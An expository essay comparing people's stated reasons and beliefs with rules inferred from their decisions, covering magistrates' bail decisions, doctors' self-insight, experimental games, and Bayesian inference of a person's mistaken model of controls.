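All eight of Ruth's decisions fit the rule "do what the prosecutor asks". They fit "go by the charge" equally well, because the prosecutor objected in exactly the cases where the charge was serious. They also fit a matching heuristic in which either fact is enough for custody, and a weighted sum that gives two points for an objection, two for a serious charge and one for each of the other facts, with a threshold of three points for custody. Her record would be equally consistent with her saying that she goes by the charge or that she obeys the prosecutor, and even eighty more cases like these would not show which rule she uses.

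Two new cases would. In both, the defendant has a fixed address and no past conviction.

| Rule | Serious charge, no objection | Minor charge, objection |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the prosecutor asks | Bail | Custody |
| Go by the charge | Custody | Bail |
| Either is enough | Custody | Custody |
| Weighted sum (two points in each case) | Bail | Bail |

Each rule predicts a different pair of decisions, so if Ruth is consistent, her answers will rule out at least three of the four.

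Prosecutors object to bail mainly when the charge is serious, so real courts supply few cases in which these two cues point in different directions. A researcher can invent such cases, but magistrates may not treat a page of invented facts as they would treat a defendant. She can also observe real hearings, but there the cues tend to occur together. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami (2001) used both methods in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*.

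### Two courts and 342 hearings

Most magistrates in England and Wales are unpaid members of the public who sit in small groups called benches. Whenever they adjourn a criminal case, they decide whether to release the defendant unconditionally, release him on conditions such as living at a particular address, or hold him in prison. Under the Bail Act 1976, they must consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's previous convictions, bail record and community ties, and anything else that appears relevant.

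Dhami and a second observer watched 342 of these decisions, 183 in a London court and 159 in a suburban court outside the city, and recorded 25 facts about each. She counted both conditional bail and custody as punitive decisions. For each court, she set aside 60 cases at random, fitted her rules to the rest, and used them to predict the decisions in those 60. She repeated this ten times, and the table gives the average share of decisions each rule predicted correctly.

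| | Suburban court | London court |
|---|---|---|
| Matching heuristic, cases used for fitting | 95% | 96% |
| Matching heuristic, cases set aside | 92% | 86% |
| Weighted sum, cases used for fitting | 89% | 82% |
| Weighted sum, cases set aside | 80% | 73% |
| Always guessing the commoner decision | 59% | 54% |

The heuristic for the suburban court predicts a punitive decision if the prosecution wanted conditions or custody, if the previous bench had imposed either, or if the police had, checked in that order. The heuristic for the London court starts with whether the defendant has a previous conviction for a similar offence, followed by the decisions of the police and the previous bench. Dhami published the court study in 2003 as *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* and concluded that the benches were "passing the buck".

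The figures are good evidence that the benches mostly agreed with the prosecution, the police and earlier benches, but weaker evidence of why they agreed. A prosecutor who has read the file will tend to ask for custody in the cases where a careful magistrate would order it anyway, which is the difficulty with Ruth's first eight cases. In the 2003 paper, Dhami answers that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, so benches that followed those decisions could not have been indirectly following the facts. But her thesis reports that, in the minority of cases where the court had the information, the police decision correlated substantially with the defendant's convictions and bail record. A later bench may also have an innocent reason for following the previous one. A defendant is entitled to only two fully argued bail applications, so the later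 bench may have nothing new to consider.

The percentages make the exact rules look more certain than they are. The London benches lacked information on previous convictions in 136 of their 183 cases, and on the police decision in just as many, so their rule often depended only on what the previous bench had done. The order of the questions also varied across the ten rounds, and Dhami chose the lists above as typical illustrations.

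The contest also doesn't rule out that magistrates weigh facts against each other. The weighted sum had to use all 25 facts, with weights and a threshold set by a simple formula, whereas the heuristic could use whatever number of facts fitted best. For yes-or-no facts, a weighted sum can copy any matching heuristic by giving one point to each fact on the heuristic's list and none to the others, with a threshold of one. So a weighted sum with freely chosen weights could have fitted the decisions at least as well as the heuristic did, though it might have predicted new ones worse.

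In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) tried to compare the heuristic with a weighted sum more fairly. They used 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town and let the number of facts vary in both kinds of rule. They also noticed that the heuristic can be built from either the number or the share of people punished severely. Suppose a judge severely punishes 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women. The heuristic could predict severe punishment for men, because more men received it, or for women, because a larger share of them did. Dhami's court heuristic used numbers, and a heuristic built that way did significantly worse on the traffic cases than a well-built weighted sum. When Leiser and Schatzberg used shares instead, the two rules tied.

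The matching heuristic and the weighted sum tied, but each predicted only about 60 per cent of the cases kept back for testing, where guessing would get 50 per cent, so neither captured much of what the judges were doing. The heuristic used far fewer facts, under two on average against six to nine for the weighted sum. Leiser and Schatzberg's facts included no cue like a prosecutor's request or an earlier court's decision. Their result therefore undermines the claim that a matching heuristic describes judges better than a weighted sum does, but not the claim that English benches follow the prosecution and the police.

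They also found a pattern that neither kind of rule would detect by considering facts one at a time. One judge gave above-average punishments to 89 per cent of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court. The figure was below 50 per cent for Arab defendants who appeared, and for Jewish defendants whether or not they appeared. The researchers wanted to compare such patterns with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decide.

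### What the magistrates said

The weighted sum in the bail study represents a legal ideal, in which a bench considers and balances everything relevant. No magistrate had claimed to work that way, so a court's departure from the ideal would not show that magistrates' actions differed from their words. To get their own account, Dhami sent a questionnaire to the magistrates she had observed, asking them to list the information they considered important in bail decisions. About half of those in the suburban court replied, as did 45 per cent of those in London.

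The magistrates mostly named facts from the Bail Act. None of them mentioned the police decision, which is on both courts' lists. In the suburban court, two named the prosecution's request and two named the previous court's decision. The London magistrates were right about one factor, previous convictions, which nine of them named and which is the first item on their court's list.

This is only a loose mismatch. The captured rule describes a whole court, in which about 55 magistrates sat in various combinations. The magistrates who didn't mention the police may be the ones who ignore them when deciding. People asked what is "important" may also say what ought to matter rather than what they use.

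Her experiment with invented cases allows a closer comparison, because it captured a separate rule for each of 81 magistrates. Each magistrate decided 27 cases built from nine facts that varied independently, and seven more cases for testing. For 61 magistrates, the heuristic that best matched their decisions used a single fact. Only 13 of these 61 put that fact first when ranking all nine by importance, though random ranking would have produced about seven. Across all 81, the correlation between stated and captured rankings averaged 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The magistrates tended to rank the facts named in the law higher than their decisions warranted, and facts such as the defendant's gender lower.

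Some magistrates may have known their real reasons and chosen not to give them. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to her, worried that she was "bringing race into it". Race was a deciding fact for only five magistrates, and four of them were harsher on white defendants. Dhami suspects that magistrates had guessed what she was looking for.

But the captured rankings are unreliable too. The heuristics predicted only 66 per cent of the test decisions. And if a magistrate goes by one fact, the ranking of the other eight derived from 27 cases is mostly noise, which even a magistrate with perfect self-knowledge could not reproduce. The 13 out of 61 is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the 0.09, because it concerns only the fact that seemed to matter.

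Burglars were much better at identifying the cues they used. In *Simply criminal*, Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011) showed each of 40 burglars 20 photographs of houses and asked whether anyone was at home. A matching heuristic again predicted their answers better than a weighted sum, and the most important cue was whether a vehicle was outside. Most burglars correctly named the top cue in their own captured rule. They explained each answer in their own words as they gave it, then rated the importance of eight cues over all the houses. The explanations matched the captured rules better than the ratings did.

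Part of the magistrates' trouble may come from how they were asked. People can more easily say what they noticed about a particular house than assign a number to each feature they notice in houses generally. A burglar also has no reason to be embarrassed about looking for a car, and no law tells him what he should look for, as an Act of Parliament does for magistrates.

### Doctors choosing their own rule from a set of twelve

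In studies from 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty tested recognition instead of asking for numbers. Students judged how attractive they found job offers or room-mates, and the researchers inferred a rule from each student's judgements. Later, the students tried to pick out their own rules from a set that included other students' rules. They succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing.

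Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tried this on British family doctors. The doctors read about invented patients, each described by a dozen or so facts, and said how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug or, in another task, a preventive treatment for migraine. From these answers, Harries estimated how much weight each doctor gave to each fact. The doctors also rated how important each fact was. About ten months later, 32 of them looked at bar charts showing the weights of twelve doctors, including their own, and chose three that might be theirs. Three charts picked at random would include the doctor's own a quarter of the time.

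*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) reports that doctors recognised their own stated ratings no better than the weights inferred from their decisions. In the cholesterol task, 17 of 30 doctors identified the chart of their inferred weights, and 18 of 30 identified the chart of their stated ratings. In the migraine task, the figure was 12 of 30 for both charts.

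The cholesterol scores are far above chance, so this does not mean that they recognised neither. The migraine scores are doubtful. Harries gives them a probability of 0.029, which is the chance that 30 guessers would score exactly 12, but the chance of 12 or more is about 0.051. It is also unsurprising that doctors forgot their own ratings in ten months. Reilly and Doherty's students recognised their stated rules better than their captured ones in three of four conditions, perhaps because some remembered an odd number they had given.

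Success at this task also depends on the other charts. The doctors agreed with each other more about migraine than about cholesterol, so the migraine charts looked more alike. Someone who picks the chart that looks like good medicine will find his own if he happens to be typical. Harries found signs of this in the stated ratings, where the doctors who recognised their own tended to have ratings closer to everyone else's. She found no such pattern in the weights captured from the cholesterol decisions. The doctors had never seen those charts before, so the 17 successes out of 30 are good evidence that many of them knew something about their own way of deciding.

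The doctors may know mostly which facts they look at, rather than which facts influence their decisions. Harries had 30 of them judge cholesterol patients again on a computer that hid each fact until they pressed a button for it. They typically looked at about six facts per patient, but only about four influenced their decisions. For the 19 doctors who had kept to roughly the same rule in both tasks, the importance ratings correlated 0.65 with how often a doctor looked at each fact and only 0.46 with how much it influenced the doctor's decisions. A doctor who always checks the family history but hardly ever acts on it may remember checking it and so rate it as important. Alternatively, Harries points out, doctors may both look at facts and rate them according to a shared idea of what a doctor should consider.

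Harries tested whether some facts looked overrated only because a weighted sum misses effects where one fact matters only if another is present, and concluded that such effects were not the explanation. For example, a patient's attitude to taking drugs matters only if there is a medical case for the drug. If few of the patients need it, attitude will get a small weight over all of them, even though a doctor who calls it very important is correct about the patients who do need it.

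Captured weights can leave out reasons that a doctor could easily explain. Some doctors withheld the cholesterol drug from smokers to make them quit. A doctor who thought smokers weren't worth treating would have the same negative weight for smoking. The two kinds of doctor would treat a smoker differently once he had quit, but a researcher would have to ask them to find that out.

### Comparing two estimates

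In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) argues that all such studies compare one estimate with another. Researchers estimate a person's rule from a limited number of decisions, and her beliefs about that rule from her answers to particular questions. When the two differ, either estimate may be wrong.

For example, suppose a doctor knows exactly how she decides. Her captured weights correlate 0.7 with the weights she really uses, because the researcher saw only a hundred decisions and she was tired for some of them. Her ratings also correlate 0.7 with her real weights, because she isn't used to expressing weights as numbers. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the researcher will find a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between her captured weights and her ratings. This is about what Harries found, so a correlation this size does not show that doctors lack self-knowledge.

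Researchers can better estimate the rule a person uses by presenting some cases twice, to see how consistent the person is, and by testing the rule on new cases. They can better estimate the rule the person believes they use by asking about it in several ways, as in the burglary study. Researchers never know the true weights a person gives to different factors, but they have trained language models to use known weights and then asked the models about them.

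Evans and colleagues ran somewhat more controlled experiments in *Explicit and implicit processes in multicue judgment* (2003). They trained volunteers to make predictions from several cues, some of which could be irrelevant, and gave them feedback that was partly random, as in working life. They then worked out the rule each person was using and compared it with that person's ratings of the cues. They concluded that people's judgements came partly from ideas they could report and partly from learning they could not. On the harder tasks, people learned little that they could state, but their stated ideas still influenced their judgements for the worse. Unlike a catcher's mistaken theory, which seems to do his catching no harm, a doctor's or magistrate's may well affect some of her decisions.

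### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked for a reason, they infer one as an observer would, from common ideas about what usually causes what. In one demonstration, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

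Ben Newell and David Shanks replied in a 2014 review that position may not have been the reason for the shoppers' choices. Shoppers tend to work from left to right. If they compare each new pair with the best one so far, and switch whenever the new one seems no worse, they will often choose a pair at the right-hand end. A shopper who did this was judging quality throughout and told the truth about it. Position affected only which pair she saw last. Newell and Shanks were applying Shanks and St John's information criterion.

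That is a good reply about the stockings experiment, but Nisbett and Wilson's idea also predicts that outsiders can guess what people will say about themselves. The magistrates' answers fit this prediction quite well, since anyone who had read the Bail Act could have written most of them. Harries's finding that doctors resembled each other more in the rules they stated than in the rules she inferred from their decisions fits it too. But her recognition results count against the strongest version of the idea, because general knowledge of what doctors consider would not help a doctor pick out her own rules from those of twelve doctors.

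An assessor could use this by asking a colleague to predict what a doctor will prescribe, or what she will say about it. If the doctor's own account predicts her prescriptions no better than the colleague's guess, asking her added little.

### Rating one's own ability

Policy capturing shows which facts a person uses but not whether she uses them well. Dhami did not measure whether the bail decisions were right. Even if they were, a bench that always follows the prosecution would be taking its answers from someone else, like Zerner with his basketball ranking. Only cases in which the prosecutor had asked for the wrong thing would test the bench's own judgement.

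People might still know how well they decide without knowing how they decide. The magistrates were confident, but their confidence was weak evidence of how well they decided. In another of Dhami's experiments, some magistrates received extra information of the kind that bail information schemes collect about defendants for the courts. They became more confident, but their decisions stayed the same.

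In 2006, Dave Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of their own competence and an outside measure of it. Seven showed a positive relation, and the other 13 showed little relation, none or an inverse one. In a number of studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses on abilities ranging from schoolwork and languages to sport and medicine. They found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their performance. If both follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will perform better about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rakow's point applies here too, because exams and supervisors' reports are also imperfect measures, and their errors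 lower the correlation. Even so, those measures would have to be very inaccurate for the correlation to be only 0.29 if people judged their own ability really accurately.

The least able people may not be the worst judges of themselves. People at the bottom of a scale can only err by placing themselves too high, so random errors alone would make the weakest performers look overconfident. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used statistical methods that avoid this problem to study 929 people who estimated their own intelligence and then took a test. They found no reliable sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than high scorers.

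Zell and Krizan also found that people rated themselves more accurately on specific skills, and on tasks that were familiar, simple or objectively scored. A hospital that has to rely on a new doctor's word should therefore ask whether she can put in a chest drain tonight, rather than how good she is at emergency medicine. It should also record her answers so that it knows how much to trust her next answer.

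## Players in experimental games: stated expectations and actual moves

Researchers who study magistrates and doctors have to estimate how much each fact matters to a person, both from her decisions and from her own account. Economists avoid part of this difficulty by paying people to play games in a laboratory. A *game* here is any situation in which each person's earnings depend on the others' choices as well as her own. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so once a player says what she expects her opponent to do, the experimenter can calculate which move should earn her the most and see whether she makes it.

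### A game with three moves each

The table shows one of ten games that students in London played in 2004, with simpler labels for the moves. The game comes from *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, an early version of a study by the economist Pedro Rey-Biel. Nina chooses a row and Omar chooses a column, at the same time and without talking. In each cell, the first number is Nina's payoff in pounds and the second is Omar's.

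| | Omar: X | Omar: Y | Omar: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina: A | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Nina: B | 10, 2 | 1, 11 | 4, 8 |
| Nina: C | 11, 1 | 8, 4 | 2, 10 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to £12, which makes this a *constant-sum* game, where one player can gain only what the other loses. If Nina thought Omar was equally likely to choose X, Y or Z, she would expect an average of £6.33 from A, £5 from B and £7 from C, so she should choose C.

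But Omar should never choose X, because Z pays him more whatever Nina does, and Y pays him more than Z only if she chooses B. Suppose Nina works this out and says that, of ten people in Omar's position, one would choose X, two would choose Y and seven would choose Z. On those figures, A should earn her (1 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 7 × 5) ÷ 10 = £5.50, against £4.00 for B and £4.10 for C. A is therefore her *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff given a stated set of expectations. If she plays C anyway, her move doesn't fit her stated expectations, but it does fit the assumption that Omar chooses at random, which may be her model in use.

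To give players a reason to state their expectations honestly, experimenters often pay for accuracy with a *quadratic scoring rule*. Suppose Nina states a probability r that Omar will choose Z. A simple version of the rule starts with £1 and deducts (1 − r)² if he does choose Z, or r² if he doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is p, the average deduction she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

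The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she says, and the second is zero only if she states p, so she loses the least on average by being honest, though not by much. If she thinks the probability is 70 per cent, she loses 21 pence on average by saying so and 25 pence by saying 50 per cent.

The rule also assumes that Nina cares only about her average winnings. A cautious player might give a forecast closer to the middle than she believes, or choose a move that insures her against a wrong forecast. Rey-Biel discouraged such insurance by paying at most £2 for a forecast and up to £11 for a move.

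### Moves that don't fit the forecasts

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, players failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

The statements also showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves. In the 2004 working paper of the same title, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker wrote that players seemed to pay more attention to their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, say roughly that people moved as if their opponents chose at random, but predicted that their opponents would make the best move against a random player. In Nina's game, this means playing C while predicting that Omar will play Z, which would earn him an average of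 £8.33 against a random opponent.

Nina may also believe exactly what she said and have chosen her move by mistake. To allow for such mistakes, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a single statistical model, with noise in the decisions, to the moves and the statements together. They rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent.

Nina's game shows how data could lead to such a result. If she believes what she said, B and C are about equally bad for her, so she should choose each by mistake about equally often. Suppose 40 of a hundred players who made her statement chose C and only five chose B. Mistakes would explain this badly, but a second set of beliefs, in which Omar chooses at random, would explain why so many chose C. The test compares a model in which one set of beliefs produces both moves and statements with a model that allows two sets. If the second model fits the data better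 by more than chance would allow, the test rejects the combination of a single set of beliefs and the kind of noise in the model. A single set of beliefs with a different kind of noise might still explain the data.

The players may also have wanted something other than the most money for themselves. In many games the total payoff varies from cell to cell, so a generous player might give up a little to earn her opponent a lot. Constant-sum games remove this motive. Rey-Biel reports in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* that 78 per cent of moves in such games were the ones game theory predicts, where each player's move is a best response to the other's (A and Z in Nina's game). Across all his games, 67 per cent of moves were best responses to the player's stated beliefs.

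Rey-Biel's rate was well above the one Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. Generosity can explain little of the difference, because his rate was only four percentage points higher in constant-sum games than in other games. He had also made the task easier to understand. His tables showed payoffs in pounds instead of points that players had to convert, and he asked how many of ten people would choose each move instead of asking for the probabilities of one person's choice.

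Wolff and Folli collected the best-response rates from seven studies, which range from 52 to 89 per cent. The highest rate comes from a 2013 study by Charles Manski and Claudia Neri. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter found 75 per cent in 2002. The table compares some of these rates, and Wolff and Folli's own, with the rate a player would achieve by choosing at random.

| Study | Moves available to each player | Best responses to stated beliefs | Random choice |
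|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, other order | 3 | 52% | 33% |

Rey-Biel's 69 per cent is arguably a better result than Nyarko and Schotter's 75 per cent, because it is slightly more than halfway between chance and a perfect score, while theirs is exactly halfway.

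In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) led players through a structured deliberation before each game, which offered three possible moves. Only just over half of the moves were consistent with the values and beliefs the players had stated, so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mismatch.

### A new belief for every question

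Wolff and Folli offer a rival explanation, *belief sampling*, which doesn't require players to use a second model. Suppose Nina and an opponent each choose one of two boxes, left or right, and she wins if they choose different ones. She should choose right if she thinks he is more likely to choose left. In standard theory, she settles on a single probability that he will choose left and uses it for everything. In belief sampling, she has a range of probabilities in mind and draws one at random whenever she needs it. She draws once to choose her move and again to state her belief, so the two may not agree.

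For example, suppose Nina started with no idea which way her opponent would go and then saw three earlier players choose, two of whom went left. A Beta(3,2) curve, whose height at x is 12x²(1 − x), describes her uncertainty about the probability x that he will go left. Her average belief is 0.6. The share of the curve below one half is 4(½)³ − 3(½)⁴ = 0.31, so 31 per cent of her draws from it will imply that he is more likely to go right. Her move will seem inconsistent with her statement whenever the draw behind one is below one half and the draw behind the other is above it. This happens with probability 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43, even though each move fits her latest draw.

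Now suppose she has seen 48 earlier players, 29 of whom went left. Her curve is Beta(30,20), which has the same average, 0.6, but is much narrower. Only about 8 per cent of her draws fall below one half, and her move and statement disagree about 14 per cent of the time. A theory in which people slip more often when they lose less by it would predict the same error rate in both cases, because choosing the wrong box lowers her average payoff by the same amount.

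Wolff and Folli tested their idea in a game with four boxes. Each of 55 people played 24 rounds against the recorded choices of 360 earlier participants, and won €7 for choosing a different box from a randomly picked earlier participant. Before choosing, they saw a sample of the earlier choices, which ranged in size from none to all 360. After choosing, they gave a probability for each box.

Wolff and Folli expected people who saw more of the earlier choices to act more consistently, but they didn't. The researchers turned to belief sampling only after seeing this result, and it suggests a reason. Information that agrees with what a player already thinks narrows their spread of beliefs, but information that contradicts it can leave them less sure than before, unless there is enough of it to change their mind.

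To look for both effects, the researchers separated the rounds by whether the player's statement agreed with the sample about which box was least popular. When the two agreed, the fitted best-response rate rose from about 74 per cent for very small samples to 81 per cent for the full 360. When they disagreed, it fell from about 62 to 47 per cent. A further analysis of individual decisions confirmed the fall, but the rise was not distinguishable from chance.

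Carelessness could also produce the fall. Someone who has just seen 354 choices and still names the wrong box as the least popular may not be paying attention, which would also make her move less likely to fit her statement. In the last round everyone saw all 360 choices, so nothing was left uncertain, yet the results followed the same pattern. Wolff and Folli attribute this to other kinds of error, or to players who didn't realise they had the complete record.

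### Asking twice

A more direct prediction of belief sampling is that people will contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Wolff and Folli had 58 new participants play six rounds. The participants stated their probabilities, then had to state them again seven seconds later with no new information. Only five named the same box as least likely both times in every round, and 43 changed their answer at least twice.

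The two answers agreed on the least likely box in 199 of 348 cases, or 57 per cent. In the main experiment, best-response rates were below 60 per cent in four of the first six rounds. In these early rounds, people's moves matched their stated beliefs about as often as their two statements matched each other. A researcher who asked for beliefs only once could easily have blamed the whole mismatch between moves and statements on a failure to act on beliefs.

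In the instructions, the researchers said they wanted to know whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged people to change theirs. But this doesn't explain why people were about 20 percentage points more likely to repeat their first answer if their move had fitted it. Inattention in particular rounds might, since it would spoil the move and both answers.

Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for their beliefs about the same game five times without telling them any results. On average, a person's highest and lowest answers were 23 percentage points apart. Changes in a person's answers also predicted her moves, so the answers probably reflected real shifts in what she believed. This supports the idea that beliefs vary from moment to moment, but it counts against the strict version of belief sampling, in which a player makes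 a completely new draw for her move. Her latest statement would then predict the move no better than her earlier ones. Perhaps people sometimes use the same draw for both the statement and the move.

Friedman and Ward also estimated how well they could predict each person's moves if they ignored either the variation in her beliefs or the noise in how she acted on them. The two predictions were about equally good, which suggests that shifting beliefs and imperfect choices both matter.

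Belief sampling is less able to explain Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's finding that statements show deeper thinking than moves. If Nina draws both her moves and her statements from the same spread of beliefs, she should think of Omar's incentives equally often in both. Random draws can explain why the two are inconsistent, but not why her statements would be consistently more thoughtful. Wolff and Folli's own game can't test this because, as they point out, there is no obvious way to think more strategically about it.

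Some players' behaviour fits neither account. In a third experiment with 110 people, the aim was to avoid the opponent's box, but in at least half of the rounds 30 players chose the box they had called the opponent's most likely choice. They may have misunderstood the game. Wolff and Folli had decided in advance to exclude such players. Among the rest, those who felt surer of a forecast were slightly more likely to act on it.

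### Inferring expectations from the record

When two people play the same game many times, a researcher can use each player's past moves to estimate what the other expects. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, compared these inferred beliefs with the ones players stated. They suggest that a player may feel drawn to a move without being aware of any belief behind it. If so, a player who is asked for her belief has to work it out, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people work out reasons for their choices, and her estimate may be no better than the researcher's.

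The participants played 36 rounds with the same partner. The first player chose up or down, and the second chose left or right. Up and left earned the first player $3.80. Down and right earned the first player 20 cents, and the other two combinations earned the second player 20 cents. In those three cases, the other player earned nothing.

A simple way to infer a player's belief that the partner will go left is to take the share of past rounds in which the partner did so, giving recent rounds more weight. Suppose the partner went left, right and then left, and each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one after it. The inferred probability of left is (0.81 + 1) ÷ (0.81 + 0.9 + 1) = 67 per cent. Rutström and Wilcox also used a refined version that accounts for how the partner has tended to respond after each combination of moves.

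Among the up-down players, the average correlation with their moves was 0.29 for the refined estimates, 0.27 for the simple ones and 0.21 for the stated beliefs. The difference between the refined estimates and the stated beliefs was borderline statistically significant. The estimates had an advantage because Rutström and Wilcox had chosen the estimates' settings to fit the same moves. The stated beliefs predicted whether a player would switch moves somewhat better than the simple estimates did, but no better than the refined ones.

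Nyarko and Schotter had found the opposite in 2002: stated beliefs predicted moves better than inferred ones did. Their game had no prize as tempting as $3.80, which may partly explain the difference, because that prize also seems to have affected what happened when the experimenters asked for beliefs.

Rutström and Wilcox had 46 pairs state probabilities under a scoring rule, while 40 pairs just played. Stating probabilities changed how the up-down players moved in the first 12 rounds. According to the fitted model, those who just played began as if their partners had an 89 per cent chance of going left, and those who stated probabilities as if the chance were 45 per cent. In the first round, the partners actually went left 40 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively. The 89 per cent estimate is rough, with a standard error of 29 points, but it fits the researchers' suggestion that the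 big prize attracted people to "up" until the question made them think about what their partners wanted. Those who just played needed about 20 rounds for their inferred expectations to become as realistic.

The left-right players, who had no big prize, didn't noticeably change how they played. Neither did another 46 pairs who guessed their partner's next move without being paid for accuracy. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, who had varied the order of the tasks as early as *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), found that asking for beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later moves.

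### Forecasting a player and judging her

When someone plays a familiar partner, her record probably predicts her next move better than her stated expectation does if one outcome is very tempting. Her stated expectation may be the better predictor if no outcome is. Only two experiments support this. If there is no record, her stated expectation is still useful. In the three-move games that Wolff and Folli list, people made the best response to their stated expectations between 52 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. A forecaster could instead ignore the stated expectation and assume that she expects her opponent to move at random. That should work in games like Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's, but in Rey-Biel's constant-sum games, simple models of this kind predicted moves less well than standard game theory did.

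A player who forecasts her opponent's move from his incentives shows that she understands his position. She could probably advise someone else on what he will do, but she may not act on the forecast herself. Some language models likewise reason correctly about a game and then choose a move that doesn't follow from their reasoning. Asking for a forecast before every move may also help her play better, so an examiner who does this might overestimate how well she will play without being asked.

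When a player's moves don't match her forecasts of what her opponent will do, asking for her forecast more than once helps to show what is wrong. If she gives the same forecast every time and keeps moving against it, she probably knows enough about her opponent and needs help using what she knows. If her forecasts keep changing, she may be inconsistent because she is unsure, and learning more about her opponent could help.

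A player who always acts on her forecasts may still play badly, because the forecasts may be wrong. On average, people in Wolff and Folli's main experiment gave a probability of 25.4 per cent to the box their opponent had chosen, barely more than the 25 per cent they would have given it by treating all four boxes as equally likely. Acting on those forecasts would probably have won them little more than choosing a box at random.

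## Steering with a wrong idea of the controls: inferring a model from actions

Players in experimental games can usually say what they expect, and the experimenter knows what each outcome pays them. Someone steering a vehicle may be unable to say what she expects the controls to do, but her mistakes can reveal it. A driver who has just switched from a heavy old van to a small car will brake too hard at first, as if she still had the van's brakes.

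### Two presses of a button

Suppose Lena moves a marker along a row of cells on a screen. She may press a button up to four times. The goal is four cells away and each press moves the marker one cell, but she can't see the marker until the session is over, so she can't correct herself. She presses twice and stops, halfway to the goal.

Lena may understand the button and have slipped, or she may think that each press moves the marker two cells. To compare these explanations, a researcher needs a rule for how likely each action is, given what Lena believes and wants. The usual rule makes better-looking actions likelier, without making the best one certain:

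P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) ÷ [sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) over every action b open to her]

Q(a) is how good action a looks to Lena, given what she thinks the button does, and σ is how noisy her choices are. When σ is close to zero, she nearly always takes the action that looks best, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists use this rule to infer people's preferences. In the economists' version, the noise represents things that matter to her but that the researcher can't see, rather than carelessness.

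Let Q(a) be minus the number of cells by which Lena expects action a to miss the goal, and let σ be 0.72. Each extra cell of expected error then makes an action about a quarter as likely.

| Presses | Expected miss if she thinks a press moves 1 cell | Probability | Expected miss if she thinks a press moves 2 cells | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | under 1% | 4 | under 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 2 | 6% |
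| 2 | 2 | 5% | 0 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 19% | 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | 75% | 4 | under 1% |

Most people understand a button like this, so the researcher starts by giving the correct model a probability of 0.9 and the mistaken one 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the probability of what Lena did, which is about 0.05 under the correct model and 0.9 under the mistaken one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of the mistaken model is

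(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 = 0.67

If Lena again presses twice on a second identical trial, the same calculation, starting from 0.67, gives 0.97, because a careful person is unlikely to make the same slip twice. This assumes that one slip doesn't make another more likely. If Lena had a sore finger that day, for example, 0.97 would be too high.

People seem to make similar inferences without explicit calculation. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had people play a treasure hunt in which they could pay to watch an expert who knew which of several wizards held a useful amulet. The players didn't know which wizard had it or which treasure the expert wanted. On one map, they watched for an average of 2.9 steps, by which time the expert had turned towards one of the wizards. With two more wizards on the map, they watched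 for an average of 7 steps. A model that combined the choice rule with Bayes' rule produced similar watching times.

### A different goal behind the same presses

So far, the researcher has assumed that Lena wants to stop four cells away. Suppose instead that she understands the button, wants to stop two cells away, and minds each cell of error twice as much. Two presses now look best to her, and all her probabilities match those in the last column of the table. However many times she repeats the trial from this starting point, her presses will fit both explanations equally well.

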